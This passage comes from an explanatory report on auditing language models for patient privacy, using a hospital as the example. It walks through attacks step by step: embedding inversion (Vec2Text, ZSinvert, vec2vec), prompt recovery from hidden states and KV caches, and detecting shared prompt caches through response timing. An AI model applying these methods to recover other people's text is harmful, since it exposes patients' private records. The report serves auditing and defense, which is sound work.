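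The researchers also prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not reach a solution that separates memorization from general features. When they tried to force a separation by letting repeated stories change only one group of neurons and all other stories only another, the model learned less. The second group also came to depend on the first, so switching off the first group made predictions worse.

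Their own method lets every story train most of the network:

1. Give each training text an identifier, and give all copies of the same text the same one.
2. Set aside some neurons in each MLP layer as sinks, 30% in the main experiment. The other 70% are shared and always active.
3. Use the identifier to choose a fixed subset of the sinks, again 30%, and keep the other sinks switched off whenever the model trains on that text.
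4. After training, switch off all the sinks.

Details of one story tend to fade from the shared neurons as the model trains on others. The story's sinks are inactive during much of that training, so they keep the details. When the model trains on the story again, the sinks already help predict it, so the shared neurons have less to learn from it. General patterns occur in many stories, so the shared neurons still learn them.

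Ordinary training brought the loss on the repeated stories almost to zero. With the sinks switched off, the loss was about two thirds that of a model that had not memorized the stories, and the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinarily trained one. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen text. Much of the memorization therefore remained in the shared neurons, and the researchers have not tested whether a determined attacker could extract it.

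The method depends on correct identifiers. It still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%. Smaller models also lost more of their general ability than larger ones. In a hospital archive, the same diagnosis may appear in a dozen differently worded letters, so giving each letter its own identifier would miss the repetition. Using the patient number as the identifier might solve this. Ghosal and colleagues suggest using labels for topics or data sources in future work, but they trained their models from scratch and did not try fine-tuning on records.

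Sinks would also make comparison convenient, because an auditor could score a letter on the same model with its sinks on and off. A large difference would suggest memorization. But the auditor would still have to supply the letter, because sinks are no easier to read than other neurons.

### Whether any method lists unknown text

None of these methods can list the passages a model has stored. Neuron descriptions require no candidate text, but they yield concepts rather than passages, and the curvature edit yields a mixture that nobody can read. The other methods need either the passage itself or a model that its developer prepared during training. A full account of a model's mechanisms might eventually do better, but Anthropic's interpretability team no longer puts that goal first. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift toward safety work expected to produce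 benefits immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

In the meantime, the hospital could have its model write thousands of letters without giving it a patient's name, then use the model's internal signals to pick out those that look memorized. Dentan and colleagues' classifier might do this, but they trained it on passages from a known dataset. Their non-memorized examples were all passages the model would have continued differently, so the classifier might mistake anything the model writes itself for memorized text. The curvature edit might also work if the hospital checked which letters the edited model no longer reproduces, though rare medical facts and dosage calculations would probably change too. The hospital could check the selected letters against its archive to confirm matches, but it would still find only what the model happened to write.

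## Recovering text from embeddings and hidden states

A model's weights mix what it learned from millions of texts, but an embedding or a prompt's hidden states come from a single text, so an attacker or auditor only has to work out which text produced them.

Suppose the hospital deletes a letter from its records system but leaves the letter's embedding in the search database. A person can't read a diagnosis from the embedding's several hundred numbers, but they have more than enough capacity to store one. GTR-base, an open encoder (a model that computes embeddings), outputs 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits in total. A passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs only about 480 bits.

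Training pushes the encoder to use some of that room for details. Texts with similar meanings must have similar embeddings, but a search for one letter among thousands about asthma works only if names, dates and drugs also change the embedding slightly. Anyone who can run the encoder can then test a guess at the text by embedding the guess and comparing the two embeddings.

### Guess, embed, compare, revise

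Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, turned this into an attack called Vec2Text:

1. A model trained on millions of passages and their embeddings makes a first guess at the text.
2. The encoder embeds the guess.
3. A second model receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a corrected text.
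4. The attack repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times. The strongest version keeps several candidates in each round, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, the first guess had a similarity of 0.85, with the right name but the wrong birthday and birthplace. The second correction was missing only a comma, which the third added.

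Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages (about 25 words) exactly from GTR-base embeddings, though none of its first guesses were exact. With an OpenAI encoder of the time, it exactly recovered 61% of web passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. It still recovered most of the words in the longer passages.

The researchers also tested the attack on clinical notes with invented patient names, cut to 32 tokens. It recovered the full name from 89% of the notes and the complete text from 26%. It was least accurate on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic", so an attacker might identify the patient more easily than the exact medical details.

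Vec2Text also works on other commercial encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran it with at most five corrections on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's encoder. For general instructions, the rates were 24.5% and 18.5%. The health prompts, none of which were patient records, often followed patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to recover.

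### Attacks that need less access

Vec2Text requires training new models for every encoder. For text-embedding-3-small, Elaasar and Lopes trained theirs for about two and a half days on five GPUs. ZSinvert, the attack in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), avoids this training. An ordinary language model proposes continuations of a text, and the attack keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. A second search starts from a paraphrase of the best result. A correction model, trained once on a single encoder, then improves the wording for other encoders too.

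ZSinvert seldom recovers the exact words, but GPT-4 judged that its output leaked something about the original for 82% to 92% of the Enron emails tested, depending on the encoder. This test was lenient, since any information counted and much of an office email is easy to guess. ZSinvert took only about 30 seconds per email on one GPU.

Other attacks also need less preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) describes one that works with a few leaked samples. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) explains that another, Zero2Text, needs no leaked samples but has to query the encoder.

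A thief may not even know which encoder produced the embeddings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that this offers limited protection. Their method, vec2vec, translates embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, without a single text for which the thief has both. The thief embeds unrelated texts with the known encoder and trains a translation network under these conditions:

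- Another network, trained to spot translated embeddings, should be unable to tell them from genuine ones.
- Translating an embedding there and back should return the original.
- Distances between embeddings should survive the translation.

This works to the extent that different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns, as someone could match two unlabeled maps of a country by the positions of its towns.

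To measure accuracy, the researchers checked how often a translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any other in a set of 8,192 candidates. On text like the training data, this happened in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of encoders. On medical records, it happened in 46% to 100% of cases for pairs built from the same type of base model and 1% to 60% for other pairs.

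For those other pairs, the researchers also guessed ten diseases per record from a list of 2,673. At least one guess was right for 9% to 36% of the records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% when they used the correct encoder throughout. Keeping the encoder secret would protect the hospital's patients somewhat, but not reliably. Accuracy also depended on the number of stolen embeddings, rising from 1% with 10,000 to 81% with 50,000 in one test on ordinary text. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses simpler, linear translations.

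### Longer texts

Morris and colleagues tested texts of at most 128 tokens, but a patient letter usually runs to several hundred. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) notes that earlier attacks targeted only short texts or natural images. It presents an attack on indexes that store many vectors per document page, which give the attacker more information than a single vector would.

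A single embedding of a long document probably loses detail. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in a Single Vector* that such embeddings can miss a short but decisive passage. When they embedded the parts of each document separately and combined the results into one vector, one model's score for finding a passkey hidden in texts of over 4,000 tokens rose from 30 to 90.

The hospital can't rely on this loss to protect its letters if its software splits them into short passages and stores an embedding for each, as search systems often do. Each passage may then be short enough for existing attacks to recover.

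### Adding noise

The usual defense adds a small random number to every entry of an embedding. Morris and colleagues measured how this affects search and Vec2Text on 32-token texts. In the table, search quality is a standard ranking score from 0 to 1. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the recovered text shares with the original, with 100 being a perfect match.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Search quality | BLEU of the recovered text |
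|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise of 0.01 to embeddings reduces search quality by 2% and ruins the Vec2Text attack. But this version of Vec2Text was trained only on embeddings without noise, and Morris and colleagues warned that an attacker could adapt.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. They note that when the encoder adds noise to every output, Vec2Text compares a noisy target with a noisy guess. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks until the noise obscures it. Their attack therefore trains a network to remove part of the noise from both embeddings before comparing them. The network needs no clean embeddings, because the attack can estimate the remaining error from the known statistics of the noise.

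At a noise level of 0.01, the new attack reached a BLEU score of 49 on GTR-base. Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings scored 19, and without any noise it scored 63. On medical exam questions, which were not in the attack's training data, the corresponding scores were 49, 17 and 67. The attacker must know the noise level, but can estimate it to within about 1% from ten queries with the same text.

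Zhang and colleagues had reported that ZSinvert withstands this much noise, with a word overlap (F1) of about 54 out of 100 on GTR-base, but it scored only 15 in Wang and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker query the encoder without noise, which may explain part of the difference. Assuming such access is fair when the hospital uses a public encoder and adds the noise itself.

More noise would stop these attacks but also make the search useless. *TextCrafter* (2025) tries to calibrate the noise to ease this tradeoff. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions another defense, multiplying all embeddings by a secret number. This looks weak for the many encoders whose embeddings always have length 1, since an attacker can rescale them to that length. The hospital should therefore restrict access to the embeddings as strictly as to the letters,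 and delete both together.

### What the injectivity theorem proves

Hidden states can also leave the hospital. It might run a model's first layers on its own computers and send the resulting hidden states to a vendor that runs the rest, in the belief that no patient text leaves the building. (Software that saves a KV cache stores closely related numbers.)

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts produce different hidden states. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. Then, with probability 1:

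s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

This holds for all pairs of prompts up to the model's maximum length at once. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design of GPT-2, Llama and most chat models, provided that their components are real-analytic (a type of smooth function). The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. The probability refers to the random choice of starting weights, so a typical model has no prompts for which the result fails.

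The proof treats the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. The researchers construct weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first case. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the distance is zero. Gradient steps can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot squeeze a region with volume into that set, so training doesn't make the hidden states identical either.

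The theorem doesn't cover encoders like GTR-base, in which each token's hidden state also depends on later tokens. Someone could also construct a model for which it doesn't hold, for example by giving two tokens in the vocabulary the same embedding.

### From different states to the exact prompt

Knowing that each prompt has its own hidden state doesn't reveal how to find the prompt. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are roughly 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids this search but needs the model's weights and the hidden state of every token at one layer. In a decoder-only model, each hidden state depends only on its own token and those before it:

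1. Try vocabulary entries as the first token until one reproduces the first hidden state.
2. Keep that token, and try entries for the second position in the same way.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

Recovering 20 tokens now takes at most 2.6 million trials. SIPIT needs far fewer because it uses gradients to order the entries it tries. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. With a compressed Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 10-token prompts without error in about nine minutes each. The vendor in the example has everything needed to run this attack.

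SIPIT needs the hidden states of all the tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last token's state alone identifies the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work. "Invertible" in their title therefore describes two different results, the proof and the algorithm.

A more basic objection is that the theorem treats weights and hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. The last hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying 4,000 arbitrary tokens takes about 68,000 bits, so some prompts of that length must share a last hidden state. This limit doesn't apply to SIPIT because it uses a separate hidden state for each token.

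Collisions nevertheless seem to be very rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none, even in models with weights rounded to 4 bits. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the hidden states themselves and found no collisions at 8 bits and a small number at 4 bits. The hardest pairs of prompts moved closer together as prompts got longer. Von Strauss also notes that the proof does not cover training with low-precision updates or clipped gradients, both of which are common.

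Adding noise to hidden states forces a tradeoff between privacy and usefulness, as it does with embeddings. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 noise settings on single hidden states against an attacker who tries to pick the right prompt from a list. None of the settings combined moderate privacy with moderate usefulness. On Mistral 7B, one design cut the attacker's success rate to 7%, compared with 93–95% for simpler noise that damaged the model's predictions equally. The rate rose to 100% when the attacker accounted for the shape of the noise.

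### Checking a recovered text

Text that a model generates from its weights may be invented, and an auditor needs controls to show otherwise. Text recovered from hidden states is easier to check, because the auditor can run it through the same model and compare the hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested this on 10-token texts in GPT-2. For correctly recovered texts, the total squared error was around 10⁻¹¹. A single wrong token raised it by about ten orders of magnitude by the end of the text, so an auditor can recognize a failed recovery without having the original. Most of their errors involved common words such as "the" and "and", while they recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly.

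The same check works for embeddings, but only a match that is exact up to rounding error confirms the wording. Added noise makes such a match impossible. In Wang and colleagues' test with noise, ZSinvert's texts reached an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with one encoder, but their word overlap with the originals was only 12 out of 100.

If the hospital still has a copy of the letter, it can embed the letter again and search the database for the same numbers, without inverting anything. If it uses the same encoder version and splits the letter into the same passages as before, finding no match means that this database no longer holds the letter's embedding. No test of the weights can show as firmly that the model hasn't retained the letter.

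## What long contexts, caches and saved memories retain

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's chat assistant to draft a referral for a knee operation, and the draft mentions the patient's depression, which the doctor never brought up. The model may have memorized the diagnosis during fine-tuning or read it in its context. To tell which, an auditor has to find out what text the model received and which parts affected the draft. The patient may also ask what data the hospital and its vendor still hold after the doctor closes the chat.

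### What the model received

The doctor typed one sentence, but the model may have received thousands of tokens. The software around the model assembles the context from several sources:

| Part of the context | How it gets there | What the doctor usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer writes standing instructions, and the software puts them first | Nothing |
| Saved memories | The software adds notes from earlier sessions | At most a list on a settings page |
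| Retrieved documents | A search adds passages that seem relevant to the question | At most the names of the documents |
| Tool results | The model requests a database query, for example, and the software adds the reply | Often only a note that the assistant used a tool |
| Automatic summary | When a conversation gets too long, a model condenses the older messages and the software drops the originals | Often the original messages, which the model no longer receives |

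According to *PersistBench* (2026), many assistants add every saved memory to each new session, whatever the user asks. If an assistant saves a doctor's remark about antidepressants, that remark could reach the model months later, when the doctor is writing about a knee problem.

If the hospital logs the exact input for every model run, a text search shows whether the input contained the diagnosis. A copy of the chat window isn't enough, because it leaves out the hidden parts of the input. Every run has to be logged because an assistant that uses tools may run the model dozens of times for one draft, with a different context each time. If a vendor assembles the context, the hospital depends on the vendor's log. The log is also another copy of the patient's data that the hospital will have to delete.

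### Which passages affected the answer

A passage can be in the context without affecting the answer. Context attribution measures the effect by removal. In its simplest form, leave-one-out, the auditor deletes one passage and calculates how much less probable the original answer becomes. For a context C, a passage cᵢ, a question x and an answer y:

effect of cᵢ = log P(y | C, x) − log P(y | C without cᵢ, x)

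This can find passages that a check of the answer's citations would miss. If the model misreads "no history of depression", that phrase caused the error but doesn't support the answer.

Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every passage. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences and delete each one with a probability of one half.
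2. Compute the probability p that the model would still give the original answer.
3. Repeat this with other random deletions.
4. Fit a formula that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) from which sentences remain. It gives each sentence a weight, and a penalty pushes most weights to zero.

In the experiments, 32 runs were enough, even in an example with a context of 98 sentences. So few runs can be enough because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. Like probabilistic extraction, the method requires the model's token probabilities.

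Removal can fail when two passages contain the same information. Suppose an old letter and a discharge summary both mention the depression, and the model behaves like this:

| Passages left in the context | Probability of the original answer |
|---|---|
| Letter and discharge summary | 90% |
| Letter only | 90% |
| Discharge summary only | 90% |
| Neither | 2% |

Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero, although removing both makes the answer 45 times less probable. An auditor who tested only the letter would wrongly conclude that it contributed nothing to the answer.

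Shapley values avoid this by adding the passages to an empty context in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. Here, whichever passage comes first raises the log probability by ln(0.90/0.02), or 3.8, and the other adds nothing, so each gets a score of 1.9. With 20 passages there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so researchers sample some of them. *TracLLM* (2025) discusses this approach for long contexts, and *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable on a small computing budget but not when accuracy matters more.

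ContextCite would do better than leave-one-out here, but not perfectly. Without the penalty, its formula gives both passages the same positive weight, so the auditor would notice them. But it predicts that removing one would lower the probability from 98% to 66%, when nothing changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such errors when many sources repeat a fact, and suggest checking the formula on deletions it wasn't fitted to. With ten copies of the diagnosis, a random deletion removes all of them only once in 1,024 attempts, so 32 runs would probably show no effect.

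Redundant passages can also lead an auditor to wrongly attribute an answer to the weights. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out to distinguish between what a model takes from its context and what it learned in training. Its rule attributes the whole answer to the weights if no passage has a positive score. In the example above, an auditor using this rule would conclude that the model had memorized the patient's depression. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to estimate all leave-one-out scores, but better estimates wouldn't help here because the true scores are zero.

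The hospital can avoid this mistake by deleting every mention of depression from the context at once. If the answer remains probable, the model may have memorized the diagnosis or inferred it from something else, such as a prescription. The auditor also has to consider earlier parts of the answer. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence may appear to have no source in the context, because the model can work out the age from the first.

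### Private details in long contexts

Long contexts give a model more private details to keep track of. *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) describes a benchmark that inserts phone numbers, addresses and five other kinds of private data into contexts of increasing length. The model then answers multiple-choice questions, such as how many items of a certain kind the context contains. This tests whether the model can find and count private data. A low score doesn't mean that the data are safe, because a model that miscounts the phone numbers could still copy one into a letter.

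A model may also reveal a secret without stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) trained decoders to guess a secret from text that a model wrote while the secret was in its context. The outputs of eight commercial models carried information about secret digits and yes-or-no attributes, and decoders trained on one model also worked to some extent on others. A filter that searches the hospital's letters for the word "depression" would not catch this kind of leak. But the researchers trained each decoder on many outputs, and they didn't test other kinds of secrets.

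### Caches shared between customers

The KV cache may remain on the server after the session. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the keys and values for that part are the same, so the provider can reuse them. This saves a lot of computation, but the caches are large. In Llama 3.1 8B, the keys and values for one token take up 128 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so a context of 4,000 tokens needs about half a gigabyte. Providers may move caches out of the processor's memory and share them between requests.

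Reuse makes the first token of the reply arrive sooner. If customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess and learn from a fast reply that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024:

1. One account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times.
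2. A second account sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers record the time until the first token arrives.
3. For comparison, they also time completely new random prompts.
4. They collect 250 times of each kind and test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution.

They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the time t at which the two sets differ most:

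D = max over t of (share of repeated prompts answered by t − share of new prompts answered by t)

The researchers reported caching only if a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings in each set, D had to be at least about 0.27. They used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on one service.

The researchers detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and at 7 of these, different customers shared a cache. OpenAI shared the cache for one of its embedding models between customers, but the OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested shared caches only within an organization, as both companies had documented. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI fixed the problem in its embedding service. The results therefore describe these services in 2024, and an auditor would have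 to repeat the test today. For most of the chat services, one test cost less than nine dollars.

A negative result from the timing test is weaker evidence than a positive one. The test didn't detect DeepSeek's prompt cache, even though DeepSeek discloses it and includes the number of cached tokens in its replies. The other providers with negative results may also have caches that save too little time for the test to detect.

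An outsider can't simply read the hospital's prompts from a shared cache. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional cached token, which an attacker would need to do to recover a prompt word by word. Each guess also puts the attacker's own text into the cache, which spoils repeated measurements. Gu and colleagues consider prompts that follow a known template a greater risk. If the hospital's prompts all begin with a standard form followed by the patient's name, an attacker only has to try a list of names.

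Separate caches for each customer prevent this, but researchers disagree about how much they reduce efficiency. Gu and colleagues expect little loss, because different customers seldom send prompts with long identical beginnings. *CachePrune* (2026) describes a drastic drop in reuse and much higher memory needs. The effect probably depends on how many customers use the same documents or the same long instructions.

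### Reconstructing text from a cache

Someone with access to the cache can learn far more than an outsider who only measures response times. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how services encrypt the connection to the user but almost always store and move KV caches unencrypted. Even services that process prompts inside secure hardware may keep the cache outside it for performance.

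Luo and colleagues reconstructed inputs from caches by guessing tokens and comparing the results, much as SIPIT does with hidden states. Their best attack recovered the text almost perfectly for two Llama models and partly for a third. The attack requires the weights of the model that produced the cache, and it failed completely with a different model's weights. The operator has the required weights, and anyone can download them if the model is open.

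Adding noise protected the text poorly. At ε = 10⁸, which offers no meaningful privacy guarantee, the attack still recovered much of the text, and at ε = 10⁷ the models' accuracy fell to almost zero. Luo and colleagues proposed scrambling the cache with secret transformations, but Yi, Cheng and colleagues showed in *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) that this defense fails when the service reuses its secrets across requests, and they recommended proper encryption. The hospital should treat a stored cache as a readable copy of the prompt, and ask its vendor how long caches last and who can access them.

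### Saved memories

Saved memories are much easier to audit than caches because they are usually plain text. According to *PersistBench*, ChatGPT can extract them after each message and Claude at the end of a session. The operator can search, correct and delete them, but the model may still use them in the wrong setting.

CIMemories, a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, measures whether models share personal details inappropriately. It uses invented user profiles and tasks such as a loan application or an email to a landlord, with labels specifying which details the model may share in each task. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, had a violation rate of about 26% after 48 tasks. Special training kept the rate below 5%. The measure counts a detail as leaked if the model ever shares it inappropriately, so the rate rises with more tasks partly because the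 model has more chances to leak each detail.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to be helpful can make them worse at judging when to use a memory. A fine-tuned model might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The hospital should therefore repeat its memory tests after fine-tuning, even if the training data contain nothing private.

Memory also affects how much users reveal. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) simulated 80 sessions for each of 300 user profiles, with Claude Sonnet 5 playing the users. By the later sessions, every assistant tested leaked more personal information with memory than without it. With one model, memory reduced leakage for about the first half of the run because sessions were shorter and users wrote less, so a test of only a few sessions could have given the wrong answer. Filtering reduced leakage but also made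 the assistants less useful. Claude also judged the results, which makes the human evidence valuable, although it comes from a pilot with only eight people. For all eight, more personal attributes could first be inferred while memory was on than while it was off, even though the researchers had told them not to state any.

Saved memories can reveal a diagnosis even if a search for it finds nothing. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents 288 invented cases in which several sessions together reveal something that no single session does. A patient might mention a clinic in one session, a weekly appointment in another and a drug in a third. The benchmark records which clues the software stores, which it retrieves and whether the final answer states the connection. This helps an auditor decide whether to change what the software saves or what the model may say.

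Outsiders may also be able to extract memories from an assistant. *DP-MemView* (2026) cites two attacks, MEXTRA and ADAM, that did this with ordinary questions. It also describes defenses that replace names and other private details with placeholders before the text leaves the user's device, and restore the originals afterward. The hospital could test its assistant by saving memories about invented patients, as in a canary audit, and trying to retrieve them from another account.

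Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete the memories saved from it. OpenAI explains in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it removes a deleted chat from the user's account immediately and from its systems within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it. It applies the same period to most text sent through its API, and doesn't log text for business customers with a zero-retention agreement. The statement doesn't mention saved memories, so a customer would need to ask about those separately.

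### The order to keep deleted chats

The exception for legal reasons mattered a great deal in the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but she asked whether the company could separate or anonymize chats that users wanted deleted.

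Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete. According to OpenAI, the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most users of its developer interface. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu or customers with zero retention. If a doctor deleted a chat about a patient from a personal account, OpenAI therefore still had to keep it.

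OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its challenge on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The two sides later agreed to end the order, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved this on October 9. Its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to keep new logs as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named. OpenAI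 wrote that it would store the older data separately and give access only to a small legal and security team.

On January 5, 2026, the court upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). In July, the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In early November, they were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

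### Compressing text into caches and weights

People can read logs and saved memories. Newer methods save computation by converting a text into numbers that a model can reuse, which makes the stored information much harder to inspect.

*Cartridges* (2025) introduced a KV cache that developers train instead of computing it directly from the text. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) describes the training:

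1. Split the documents into parts, and have a model write questions and answers about each part.
2. Run the model with the relevant part in its context, as the teacher.
3. Run the same model with the small trainable cache instead, as the student.
4. Adjust only the numbers in the cache until the student's token probabilities match the teacher's.

If Z is the cache and q the text of a question and answer, the training minimizes the average of:

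KL( P(· | document, q) ‖ P(· | Z, q) )

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The finished cache is as large as an ordinary cache for a text 10 to 100 times shorter. It still has plenty of room for details. In Llama 3.1 8B, a cache compressed 100 times would have over 10,000 bits for each original token, and 17 bits are enough to identify the token.

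Other methods turn a document into weights. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a model that produces another model's weights. The hypernetwork reads a document and outputs a LoRA add-on, so the hospital wouldn't have to train anything for a new letter.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies this idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. With an add-on made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's top prediction for the next token was right 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the add-on. The test supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step, so it doesn't show that the model could recite the document. If errors were independent, the model would get 50 tokens in a row right only about once in 3,600 attempts. But a patient's diagnosis may take only one or two tokens, so the model could reveal it even if it couldn't recite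 longer passages.

A model's weights can also change while someone uses it. In *vSFT* (2026), a hypernetwork converts a supervisor's written feedback into changes to an agent's weights. Other experimental models update some of their weights as they process text. If a service keeps those changes after the session, deleting the chat does not delete everything the model retained from it.

These stores are opaque, but an auditor can test them more easily than ordinary weights as long as they remain separate. The original model stays unchanged, so the auditor can compare the probability of the diagnosis with and without the trained cache or add-on. Any letter from the hospital might make medical terms more probable, so a better comparison is with a second store made from the same letter with the diagnosis removed. If the diagnosis is much more probable with the store made from the full letter,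 that store holds information about it.

The hospital can erase a whole cache by deleting every copy of its file, but removing one patient from a cache trained on a thousand letters is harder. The surest way is to retrain the cache without that patient's letters, so the hospital should keep a record of which letters went into each file. It also has to delete the questions and answers the model wrote for training, since these may state the diagnosis explicitly.

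## Unlearning methods and the relearning tests of them

Retraining a model without a patient's letters would also remove that patient's information from its ordinary weights, but repeating a large training run for every deletion request costs too much. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper unlearning methods, and have designed tests to check whether the information is gone or the model has merely stopped producing it.

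Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define the ideal. Like differential privacy, their definition compares the probabilities of possible models instead of individual weights. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the data to remove), A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models:

P[U(A(D)) ∈ S] = P[A(D without F) ∈ S]

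Differential privacy allows a limited difference between the two sides, while exact unlearning allows none. The definition also rules out overcorrection. A model that gives a patient's true diagnosis an unusually low probability differs from one that never trained on the letters, so it also fails.

### Retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), makes exact unlearning cheaper by limiting which weights a record can affect:

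1. Divide the training data into shards, with each record in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, add the data in slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. Combine the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.
5. When someone requests deletion, go back to the last copy saved before that person's slice, and retrain that one model from there.

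With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 unlearning requests on a simple dataset of purchases, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had learned from too little data. Starting from an already trained model reduced the drop to about 2 points.

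Using more shards reduces the computation each deletion requires, but it also means more models to train and store. *SoK* (2026) gives this tradeoff as the reason many researchers turned to approximate methods. The benefit of sharding also shrinks as requests accumulate. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding helps only while the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards. If 60 requests arrive together and fall randomly across 20 shards, they affect about 95% of the shards.

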